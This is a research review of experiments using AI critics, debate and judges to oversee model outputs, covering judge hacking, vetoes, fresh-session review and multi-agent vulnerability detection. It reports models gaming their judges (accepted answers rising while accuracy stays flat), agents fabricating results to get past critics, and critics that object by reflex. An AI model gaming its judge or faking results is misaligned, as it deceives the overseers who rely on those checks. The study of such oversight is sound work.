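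One successful critique persuaded the judge with a wrong calculation. The program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For three points in a line, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. The true value is 5, because it takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other. A weak critique also calculated the true value as 6, concluded that the formula was right for this case, and left the judge leaning slightly towards the program. The winning critique correctly concluded that the formula fails here, but it gave the true value as 4. The judge accepted the critique and reduced its confidence in the program to zero.

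Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer won more often with proofs that didn't work. Whether a Lean proof compiles depends on exact details, such as the name of a lemma in the library, which a judge may not know. A confident defence of a broken proof is then hard to distinguish from a sound one. Giving Sonnet more room to think also helped more than debate did on these proofs, while debate did better than extra thinking in the other two areas. (In practice, anyone with a Lean proof would simply run the checker.)

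The overall pattern was similar on 30 questions chosen more randomly. It was also similar on the programming problems when the judge could reason before answering. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than looking for the most damaging one, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from making a noisy judge more consistent, which is closer to voting than to adversarial debate.

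### Does the critic have to improve too?

Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer, because in their preliminary experiments a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N results conflict with this conclusion, suggesting that an ordinary critic provides nearly all the benefit.

Both could be right, because the two methods put very different amounts of pressure on the critic. Best-of-N selection can only choose from solutions that Sonnet has already written, whereas in a long training run the proposer can develop new habits, including some that a fixed critic never learns to answer. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic might start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. The critics also differed in ability, since Sonnet wrote its critiques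 without private reasoning and was instructed never to concede.

Neither side has strong evidence on this question. Kenton and colleagues mention their fixed critics in one sentence and give no figures. A full training run against a fixed critic, repeated with several random seeds, would settle much of the disagreement.

In a small experiment with images, adding an opposing agent prevented harm from over-optimisation but did little to help the judge with harder pictures, and the same might be true of other critics. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) extends an experiment from Irving and colleagues' original paper, in which a judge must identify a picture from a few of its parts. Here the judge saw four of 36 squares. With a fixed judge and no opponent, a more capable agent chose the wrong label more often, reducing its accuracy by between 3.1% and 22.8% across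 six sets of images. With an opponent, accuracy stayed about level, but debate was at most 2.9% more accurate than simply averaging the judge's opinion over random squares.

That resembles what Kenton and colleagues found, where debate's main benefit was that accuracy didn't fall. In the image experiment, debate's advantage disappeared when the judge also trained on the evidence that agents chose to show it. Kenton and colleagues' judge never learned from the debates, so we can't tell from their results whether a judge that learned from them would still need a critic. Mathematics is very different from an image puzzle, but this would be worth testing there too.

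### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train models with the prover-estimator protocol, in which one agent splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The task was multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the agents were small Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final claims.

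The agents barely learned. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities didn't improve steadily even though the researchers trained it directly on the checkers' verdicts. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly changed from the original model, which isn't surprising given that it received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds of training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

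In their abstract, Guan and Hou describe agents that exploit the estimator, and they attribute this to a basic mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the prover hardly changed and so can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator. The models also couldn't break a claim into relevant parts, so the results can't test a theory about what happens when models do this well. In the body of the paper, they say that their results don't refute the protocol, and they list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking as possible causes.

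Still, the failure matters for plans that depend on this kind of training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a debate-trained system could be safe. One step assumes that training will move the models towards the game's best strategies, which in theory are honest. Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this assumption with a simpler protocol and a much larger model, but their critics learned to win in ways that weren't particularly honest. No experiment has yet successfully trained models in prover-estimator debate.

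### Rewards that are harder to win by persuasion

A judge may be easier to fool when it reads a proposed answer before thinking about the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this without debate. A small model, Qwen3 4B, answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts. Zhou limited the model's room for reasoning when it answered, to keep its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These results come from 1,319 test problems and three seeds.

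The wrong answers also fooled judges that weren't used in training. In one run, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models accepted 55% of them even when all three judges had to agree, which is evidence against the idea that a varied jury would prevent judge hacking. The Qwen judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recalculate the answer and reject it if unsure.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one worked much better. The judge could see the proposed answer under both procedures, but with this requirement it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. The comparison used 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

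A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems. Qwen could solve about 93% of the problems when it had room to reason, which puts the limit at about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been recalculating independently, regardless of its instructions.

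Zhou then based the training reward on a stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented judge hacking, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

This method needs a judge that can solve the problem, but debate is supposed to help when the judge can't. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. Kenton and colleagues' judge would have faced a similar difficulty because it failed to solve a third of the held-out problems. It would have rejected even correct answers to those problems, so it couldn't have trained the proposer to solve them. Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI judges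 often gain nothing from debate, and they warn that fully automated training may therefore be unreliable for important work.

Another approach lets the critic choose what to check but not decide the result. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that a response may fail to meet, and an external tool checks whether the response meets it. The result determines the rewards, so the critic gains no advantage from a long or emphatic critique. If the response is a program, the critic could name an input and the tool could run the program on it.

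## Critics that can reject or veto an answer

A tool can settle an objection about a program by running the program, but objections to a plan, an explanation or an informal proof often have no such test. The system's designer then has to decide how much power an objection has. A critic may only advise the proposer or judge, who makes the decision, or it may have one vote among several. It may also be able to veto the answer alone or send it to a person for review. The same critics let different errors through under each arrangement.

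### The same three critics under different rules

Suppose three critics each miss 30% of faulty answers and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If any critic can veto an answer, it passes only when all three accept it. Only 0.3³ = 2.7% of faulty answers then pass, but the critics also reject 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of sound ones.

| Rule | Faulty answers that pass | Sound answers refused |
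| --- | --- | --- |
| One critic decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three can veto | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 65.7% | 0.1% |

If 80 of 100 answers are sound, vetoes stop about 19 of the 20 faulty answers and 22 of the 80 sound ones, so more than half of the vetoes are mistakes.

A system with escalation could accept an answer when no critic objects, refuse it when all three do, and send the rest to a person. It would accept 2.7% of faulty answers and refuse 0.1% of sound ones without human review. The person would read about 34 of the 100 answers, 22 of them sound.

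The effect of a critic's advice depends on which proposer receives it. If a critic objects to 70% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, and the proposer acts on 80% of the correct objections and 30% of the false ones, then 44% of faulty answers survive (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) and the proposer spoils 3% of sound ones (0.1 × 0.3).

### Errors that every critic misses

The 2.7% figure assumes that the critics miss errors independently. If 20% of faulty answers instead contain a mistake that none of the critics can see, and each critic independently misses 12.5% of the rest, each critic still misses 30% overall, but 20.2% of faulty answers get past all three. A majority vote would pass 23.4%, so the veto's advantage over voting shrinks from 19 percentage points to 3. The veto still rejects 27.1% of sound answers.

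Adding critics makes this worse. With ten critics, about 20% of faulty answers still pass, and 65% of sound answers draw an objection from at least one critic.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, an imbalance the paper calls agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides this bias because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

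The judges also tended to miss the same items. If 14 judges each caught 20% of invalid feedback independently, about 4% of it would get past all of them. In fact, about 26% did. Their false rejections were more scattered, since all 14 judges correctly accepted only about 58% of the valid feedback. Letting any one judge veto would therefore have refused up to 42% of the valid feedback and still missed a quarter of the invalid feedback. (The true cost may be lower than 42%, because some judgements had no readable label.)

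### A veto for a minority

As a compromise, Jain and colleagues rejected feedback when at least four of the 14 judges objected. This minority veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

It was still a weak filter. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 925 of them valid, it would reject about 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones, and let 52 invalid ones through. Its two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, so it estimated the share of valid feedback from each model to within 2.8 percentage points. That made it useful for measuring how good each model was, which was the researchers' aim, but it would be much less useful for deciding which feedback a student should see. The researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the rule might do worse on a new task.

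Part of the minority veto's advantage came from how it treated missing labels. About 9.7% of the judgements were missing or unreadable. The majority rule needed eight explicit approvals, so it effectively counted missing labels as rejections. Its largest error fell from 14.8 points to 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of the labels. The minority veto counted only explicit objections, so the repairs hardly affected it. Anyone building a panel has to decide how to count a critic's failure to answer.

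Jain and colleagues did better by correcting for the bias directly. Let g be the share of a model's feedback that is valid, a the share of valid feedback that a judge recognises, and b the share of invalid feedback that it catches. The judge then approves

ga + (1 − g)(1 − b)

of the feedback. With a = 0.96 and b = 0.25, a fall in g from 90% to 80% lowers the approval rate by only 2.1 points, from 93.9% to 91.8%. Using human labels to help estimate a and b, the researchers solved for g and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. This gives a better average but doesn't identify the faulty items.

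### Reviewing in a fresh session

A critic may also approve too much because it has just read the conversation that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and five errors were then planted in each. One such error made a program for counting business days treat Saturdays as working days. Claude then reviewed the work under four conditions.

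| Review | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance. Song originally reported that this lead was also significant, but it no longer was after Song excluded one same-session run. Song excluded the run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not have been model output.

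Language also complicates the comparison, because Claude wrote its fresh reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean, and the scoring program looked for Korean keywords. The results support using a new session for a second look, but not the broader claim that fresh reviews are better than same-session ones.

### How many rounds of review?

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) used the same 30 pieces of work to test whether a second round of review helps. Every review took place in a fresh session. In two conditions, the second reviewer also saw questions from the first round, either alone or with answers from a model playing the author. The table shows averages per piece of work, with the findings from both rounds combined.

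| Review | Planted errors found (of 5) | False findings | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two rounds, with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Two rounds, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two independent rounds | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second round found 15% more planted errors but produced 62% more false findings. Song attributes the false findings to "false positive pressure", in which a reviewer that has already found the obvious errors starts reporting errors that don't exist when asked for more. On one program, a reviewer found three real errors in the first round, then reported seven new ones, only one of which was real. In a pilot, some reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the work.

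The scoring exaggerates how much worse two rounds did than one. Song counted repeated findings against precision, which penalises two independent reviewers for agreeing. Without the repeats, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 0.41 for one round and 0.35 to 0.37 for two, so one round still scores higher, but by less. A real defect that nobody had planted also counted as a false finding. The second round did find more errors, with about nine false findings for each new real one, a ratio that a team checking safety-critical code might accept.

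Extra findings are more dangerous when the critic has a veto. Even a single review produced about five false findings per piece of work, so a rule that blocked work on any finding would block nearly everything. These experiments can't measure how often a reviewer would reject sound work, because every piece contained planted errors.

A later round may be worthwhile if the critic looks for something different. One fresh session found 15 errors in a draft of Song's first paper. Another, asked to check the references, found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 entries.

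Using a different model as a reviewer can also help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply have been the stronger reviewer. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Neither model caught 43.3% of the errors, compared with the 36% expected if their misses had been independent.

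A different model can raise its own false objections. Of 1,995 false findings by GPT and Gemini reviewers, a keyword search classified 136 as claims that some Claude-specific tool or feature didn't exist. These tools and features may have been too new to appear in the reviewers' training data. With a veto, the reviewers could have blocked correct work that used them.

### The "Team of Rivals"

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis that relies on vetoes and has more than 50 specialised agents. A planner writes a plan with explicit acceptance criteria, and nothing runs until the user approves it. Other agents then write and run code, and critics check the results against the criteria. One critic checks code, another charts, and a third whether the final output meets the user's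 request. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents they review.

Each critic can reject work within its own area, and the team then tries again under the same plan. If rejections continue, the system prompts the user to help revise the plan. A person also decides what to do when critics contradict each other or when the work would break a policy. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a critic to add new demands, but a mistaken criterion will mislead every critic that uses it.

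The company, Isotopes AI, reports these outcomes for 522 sessions with real users.

| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the critics on the first attempt | 130 | 24.9% |
| Recovered after the code or chart critic objected | 344 | 65.9% |
| Recovered after the output critic objected | 7 | 1.3% |
| Rejected by the user | 41 | 7.9% |

The first three rows add up to the reported success rate of 92.1%, but "success" means only that the user didn't reject the output. If a user accepted a report with a wrong total, the session counted as a success. Users can judge whether a chart answers their question, but they are less likely to notice a bad database query, which is the kind of error the critics are meant to catch.

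Comparing the 92.1% with the 24.9% first-pass rate is also misleading, because the first-pass rate measures how often critics accepted the first draft, while the 92.1% measures how often users accepted the final output. Some of the rejected drafts may have been correct. Many others had errors that an ordinary coding agent would probably have fixed after running the program and seeing it crash.

A small experiment with a known answer gives a better baseline. The task was to find a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and an expense report. A single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. That is encouraging, but the difference could be chance with so few trials, and it comes from only one task. The full system also took two to three times as long, and the company didn't test a vote among several single agents. Asking the single agent to verify its work didn't help.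 In three of five trials that began with the right answer, it switched to a wrong one.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also argue that their critics catch different kinds of error, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They multiply the share of sessions that needed a critic by the share that escaped each layer, and the result matches the 7.9% that users rejected. This isn't evidence of independence, because they calculated the shares from the same sessions. The calculation reduces to

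392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522,

which would hold however much the critics' blind spots overlapped.

All five researchers work for Isotopes AI, which charges customers for retries as well as the first attempt. Later attempts used 38.6% of the credits in sessions that needed a retry. The company therefore has an interest in showing that the critics are worth paying for. Independent experts could test whether they are by checking a random sample of the outputs users accepted.

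### What retries do to the arithmetic

Isotopes AI didn't measure false rejections, because nobody had labelled the rejected drafts as right or wrong. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that retries correct false rejections, since the team of agents will eventually produce something the critics approve.

That works well on easy tasks. Suppose 80% of drafts are sound and the system keeps drafting until the three independent critics from the earlier example all approve. It needs 1.7 drafts on average, and only 0.9% of the approved answers are faulty. The false rejections add some time but leave no question unanswered.

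On hard tasks, retries can defeat the purpose of the veto. If only 5% of drafts are sound, 41% of approved answers are faulty, because the critics see so many faulty drafts that they often approve one before a sound one arrives. Stopping after three drafts limits faulty answers to about 7% of these tasks and passes more than 80% of the tasks to a person. Escalation after repeated rejections is therefore one of the more valuable parts of the Team of Rivals design.

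### Separating concerns from rejections

A critic that can only accept or reject has to treat a vague doubt like a definite error. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system whose critics have more choices. Paimon writes and runs simulations of how atoms move. Two copies of GPT-5 review the work before an agent submits a simulation or finishes a task, and each votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious.

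A critic votes Reject for a definite error and Concern for a possible problem, such as an agent not inspecting its output files. One Reject, or a Concern from both critics, sends the work back with feedback. Malicious means that an agent knows it has failed and is fabricating results to get past the checks, and one such vote fails the task. The task also fails if the critics still want changes after two rounds of review, and the agent in charge decides what to do next.

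Suppose two independent critics each vote Reject on 3% of sound answers and Concern on another 15%. On faulty answers, each votes Reject on 50% and Concern on another 20%. If every objection were a veto, they would send back 33% of sound answers and pass 9% of faulty ones. Under Paimon's rule, they would send back only 8% of sound answers but pass 21% of faulty ones. The separate Concern label greatly reduces false rejections here, but it also lets through faulty answers when one critic votes Concern and the other does not object.

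Park and colleagues tested the committee on scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used simulation program. On a heat-conduction task, adding the critics raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%, mostly because the critics compared the scripts with the manual and noticed a missing option. On a harder task, simulating copper being deposited on a surface, the share rose from 19% to 34%. These figures cover scripts that the critics had approved, so about two thirds of the approved copper scripts were still wrong. The relevant instructions for the copper task were split between two pages of the manual, and the agents often failed to combine them.

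In a longer simulation of lithium movement in battery fluid, the critics reduced plausible but wrong results in the final stage from 17.8% to 7.5%. These are the errors a person would be least likely to notice. The main experiments compared results with and without a committee, so they don't show how much the Concern label itself contributed.

### Sending work back or stopping it

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer that could either ask for a revision or stop an action. The agents handled simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline. GPT-5.1 reviewed only the actions that would change something, such as an order or a booking. The table averages the published results for six models.

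| System | Shop: tasks completed | Shop: correct actions | Airline: tasks completed | Airline: correct actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent, no reviewer | 40.7% | 78.9% | 34.2% | 80.6% |
| Reviewer can ask for revisions | 55.3% | 81.9% | 45.0% | 89.9% |
| Reviewer can also stop actions | 54.9% | 88.2% | 43.8% | 92.0% |

"Correct actions" is the share of the changes made that were right. Most of the improvement in completed tasks did not depend on the power to stop actions, though some of it came from a separate agent that tracked each request. Stopping actions mainly prevented wrong changes, and it reduced completed tasks by about one in a hundred.

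For the shop, each increase in the strictness of the reviewing instructions made the actions more accurate but reduced the number of completed tasks. For the airline, the strictest instructions led to the most accurate actions, but moderate ones led to the most completed tasks.

Measuring only the accuracy of approved work would have missed the drop in completed tasks. When GPT-5.1 worked alone on the shop tasks and could decline to act if unsure, 96.5% of its actions were correct, but it completed only 25.4% of the tasks, compared with 60.8% without that option.

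### When a veto is worth its false rejections

Replacing a vote with a veto stops more faulty answers and refuses more sound ones. Let q be the share of answers that are faulty, m the extra share of faulty answers that the veto stops, and r the extra share of sound answers that it refuses. The veto is worthwhile if

q × m × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − q) × r × (cost of a false rejection).

For the three independent critics, m is 18.9% and r is 24.3%. If 20% of answers are faulty, a missed error has to be about five times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 5% are faulty, it has to be 24 times as harmful. If the critics share the blind spot from the earlier example and 20% of answers are faulty, it has to be 30 times as harmful.

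A veto makes sense before an agent sends a payment or deletes a database, where a mistake can do serious harm and trying again takes little effort. It makes less sense for a long informal proof that took days to produce, unless a rejected proof gets a closer look instead of being discarded.

Vetoes become much less useful when a critic is told or rewarded only to object. By the end of training, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained rarely conceded that a solution was right. Suppose such a critic objects to 95% of faulty answers and 60% of sound ones. If 20% of answers are faulty, an objection from this critic raises the chance that an answer is faulty only from 20% to 28%, compared with 64% for an objection from one of the original critics. If three critics objected this often, judged independently and each had a veto, they would reject 94% of sound answers.

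A critic that always looks for faults can still be useful if others can check the evidence for its objections. Counting objections is a poor substitute for checking that evidence, even when the reviewers are hostile. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that reviewers unanimously endorsed a software flaw that didn't exist and unanimously rejected a real one.

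## Reports from security analysis

A security vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or take control of a computer. Language models are good at finding code that looks dangerous. Deciding whether the danger is real is harder, because there may be a safeguard elsewhere in the program, or an attacker may be unable to reach the code. Several research groups have had agents debate this decision.

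False alarms are the main burden in this work, since somebody has to investigate every report. Agarwal recounts that the software project curl stopped paying for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of genuine reports below 5%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe a similar problem inside companies, where developers who get too many warnings stop reading them. They score their system with F0.3, which gives precision about three times the weight of recall.

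### Telling a flaw from its fix

Most of the benchmark studies use PrimeVul, a collection of real C and C++ code. Its test set has 435 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after its developers fixed it. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. A system gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.

Researchers have tested four multi-agent systems this way. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes VulTrial, which stages a mock trial. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonVul, which holds a debate only when its agents disagree. *VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describe systems of the same names, which look for evidence in the rest of the code base.

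| System | Pairs right | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tossing a coin for each function | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 9.2% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| VulTrial, GPT-4o | 18.6% | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| VulTrial, GPT-4o with a trained moderator | 22.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| VulAgent, GPT-4o | 26.7% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
| AEGIS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.0% | 50.3% | 36.8% |
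| ReasonVul, three different models | 40.0% | 79.8% | 40.2% |

VulTrial gets fewer pairs right than coin flips would because the two functions in a pair are so alike that a model often gives them the same verdict, which always makes the pair count as wrong. That score therefore doesn't show that VulTrial is worse than guessing. The gap between the last two columns is a better measure, because it is zero for any kind of guessing. It is 2.5 points for GPT-4o alone, 7.1 for VulTrial without training, 13.6 for AEGIS, 17.2 for VulAgent and 39.5 for ReasonVul. The mock trial thus helped GPT-4o a little, but its main effect was to make the model flag far more functions of both kinds.

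These false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in ordinary code, where few functions are vulnerable. If 10 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, a system with ReasonVul's rates would flag 8 of them along with about 400 sound ones. The actual number of false alarms should be lower, since most sound functions don't look almost identical to a vulnerable one, but developers would still see many more false alarms than real flaws.

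### The mock trial

VulTrial gives four agents different roles. A security researcher lists possible flaws in a function, with a reason and a likely consequence for each. The code's author then either refutes each claim or concedes it and proposes a fix. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board rules on every claim and grades its severity. VulTrial flags the function only if the board finds at least one valid, severe flaw that needs an immediate fix.

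VulTrial also helped a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which got 6.2% of pairs right alone and 15.6% with VulTrial. Running the whole test with GPT-3.5 and VulTrial cost $7.46, less than the $8.10 for GPT-4o alone, which scored 9.2%. Using GPT-4o in all four roles cost about $32. Widyasari and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same amount on repeated attempts and a vote would have worked as well.

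VulTrial's agents were also trained on 50 pairs of functions. Training the moderator helped most, apparently because its summaries became about 16% shorter and easier for the board to use. Training the agent that played the code's author backfired. That agent began to refute about four claims for every one it conceded, and VulTrial then cleared both functions in 72% of pairs.

The version of VulTrial with the trained moderator was worse at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones without the agent that defends the code as its author. It flagged 78.2% of the vulnerable functions and 73.6% of the fixed ones, a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 10.3 points when the author took part. Letting the author's concessions decide the verdict also worked poorly. VulTrial then flagged more than 95% of both kinds of function, because the author nearly always conceded something.

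The moderator's importance is less clear. Widyasari and colleagues report that removing it cut the share of correct pairs to 7.4%, but all four figures in that result are identical to those of a different experiment, so one set is probably a copying error.

More rounds of debate didn't improve VulTrial's accuracy. It got 22.1% of pairs right after one round, 20.0% after two and 18.6% after three. The agent playing the code's author made 1.7 concessions for every refutation in the first round and 3 in the third, and the share of fixed functions that VulTrial flagged as vulnerable rose from 47.1% to 56.1%. The drop in correct pairs is only 15 out of 435, but the extra rounds also cost more.

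### Debating only when agents disagree

ReasonVul's three agents use different models and look for flaws in different ways. One checks the function against secure coding rules. Another retrieves the most similar known vulnerability and its fix, then looks for the same pattern in the function. The third starts from a possible successful attack and works back to the code. If all three give the same verdict, that verdict is final. Otherwise they read each other's reasoning and revise for up to two rounds. If they still disagree, ReasonVul labels the function not vulnerable.

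In one example from Linux, three agents reviewed a function, and only the one that imagined attacks noticed a possible integer overflow. The other two had checked for different problems and found none, so a majority vote would have cleared the function. After reading the first agent's argument, both changed their verdicts.

On a separate validation set, Peng and colleagues found that a vote was right on 54.7% of functions, one round of debate on 59.4% and two rounds on 62.5%, after which accuracy declined. This is fairly good evidence that the procedure beats voting on the same three initial verdicts. But the debating agents also got extra attempts, and no experiment tested how they would have done if each had revised its verdict alone. On the test set, clearing the functions still in dispute after debate, rather than settling them by majority, added 4.1 percentage points to the share of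 correct pairs.

Peng and colleagues say that debate correctly settled 389 of the 542 test functions on which the agents first disagreed, and that a majority vote would have settled only 49. Since each function is either vulnerable or not, the outvoted agent would have had to be right 91% of the time, which the paper's other figures rule out. The agents flagged 283, 293 and 270 of the 435 vulnerable functions, and all three flagged the same 133. For these totals to add up, exactly two agents must have flagged each of at least 145 other vulnerable functions, and a majority vote would have got all of those right.

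The same figures show that debating only after a disagreement leaves shared errors uncorrected. ReasonVul was right on 607 of the 870 test functions, so if debate settled 389 of these, the other 218 came from unanimous verdicts. The agents reached 328 unanimous verdicts, so these were right only 66% of the time, compared with 72% for debated functions. About 110 of ReasonVul's 263 errors were unanimous verdicts that never went to debate.

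Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on ReasonVul's large lead. Judging by its scores, ReasonVul labelled the vulnerable version safe and the fixed version vulnerable in only 2 of 435 pairs, while VulTrial, VulAgent and AEGIS each made that error in 44 to 63. Its lead over VulTrial was smaller on a second benchmark, which includes the code that calls each function. There, ReasonVul got both versions right in 28.7% of pairs and VulTrial in 20.9%.

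### More evidence or more argument?

Agents that see only a single function have to guess about the rest of the program. Suppose the function copies a user's text into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length. The code is safe if every part of the program that calls the function checks the length first, but neither agent in a debate can check that from the function alone, so the more persuasive guess may win.

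VulAgent turns each suspicion into a hypothesis that other agents can check. Specialist agents look for particular kinds of problem, such as memory errors or missing permission checks. A planning agent then writes down the conditions an attack would need and the path it would take through the code. Another agent compares the conditions with the surrounding program and drops any hypothesis whose conditions cannot be met. A final agent checks whether a safeguard blocks the path.

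Wang and colleagues tested whether seeing the surrounding code helps VulAgent on SVEN, a smaller benchmark with 83 test pairs. VulAgent got 17 pairs right without that code and 22 with it, and the share of fixed functions it flagged as vulnerable fell from 60.0% to 55.4%. Both changes are encouraging, but a difference of five pairs is too small to settle the question. A similar comparison on PrimeVul is harder to interpret because the results with and without surrounding code come from different functions.

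A more revealing experiment compared a single direct judgement, a debate in the style of VulTrial, and VulAgent's series of checks. Each method received the same surrounding code and the type of flaw to look for.

| Method | Pairs right | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct judgement | 36.1% | 73.5% | 49.4% |
| Debate | 25.3% | 57.8% | 39.8% |
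| VulAgent's checks | 24.1% | 43.4% | 20.5% |

Compared with direct judgement, debate reduced false alarms by about 10 points but missed another 16% of the vulnerable functions. VulAgent reduced false alarms much further but missed even more vulnerable functions. Neither was better than direct judgement at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. The gap between the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of safe functions flagged was 24.1 points for direct judgement, 18.1 for debate and 22.9 for VulAgent. On this evidence, the extra agents only made the system less likely to flag functions, though a team that mostly wants fewer false alarms might still prefer VulAgent.

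AEGIS gathers evidence before any argument starts. One agent marks suspicious lines, and another traces where the data in those lines comes from and where it goes, across files if necessary. A third agent argues that the code is exploitable, then that it is safe, and must cite specific lines for every claim. An auditor checks the citations and can overturn the verdict if it finds a definite flaw in the reasoning.

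AEGIS did much worse when Fang and colleagues removed parts of the argument between its agents. The full system got 122 pairs right, compared with 94 without the auditor and 57 when the third agent gave a verdict without arguing both sides. Fang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the evidence matters more than the sophistication of the argument, but their results don't establish this, because every version they scored had the evidence from the code base.

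AEGIS's lead over VulTrial may come from its evidence, but the two systems also differ in their models and procedures. The model probably doesn't explain the lead, because when Wang and colleagues tested VulAgent on PrimeVul, it got 17.7% of pairs right with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model AEGIS uses, and 26.7% with GPT-4o. Agents probably need both good evidence and a procedure that makes them use it, but nobody has yet varied the two separately in one system.

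The auditor, acting as a sceptical second reviewer, overturned 186 verdicts, nearly all of them findings that a function was vulnerable. It was right in 105 cases and wrong in 81. This removed about 40% of the false alarms and 27% of the real findings. The trade-off would be more favourable in ordinary code, where false alarms greatly outnumber real flaws.

Many of the auditor's mistakes occurred because some flaws consist of a missing safeguard, while the evidence lists only what the code contains. When the third agent correctly reasoned that a check was absent, the auditor tended to dismiss this as speculation. The critic of a written proof has the same difficulty when the proof omits a case.

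### A mock trial in a working pipeline

TitanCA, a joint project of Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency, uses VulTrial as one stage of a larger system. By March 2026 it had analysed code from more than 127,000 public repositories. Developers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the vulnerabilities it found, and 118 of these had CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for known vulnerabilities.

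The first stage compares new code with a database of known vulnerable functions, and a language model checks whether each match is real. Code that passes goes to a model trained to explain its verdicts, which discards code it classifies as safe. Only the remaining code reaches the mock trial. A further stage, for use within a particular organisation, learns from the system's false alarms there.

Zhang and colleagues started with a single trained model, which found a reasonable share of the flaws but raised too many false alarms to manage. They next ran the trial in parallel with the cheaper model, then moved it to a later stage, mainly to save money, since fewer functions would then need several model calls.

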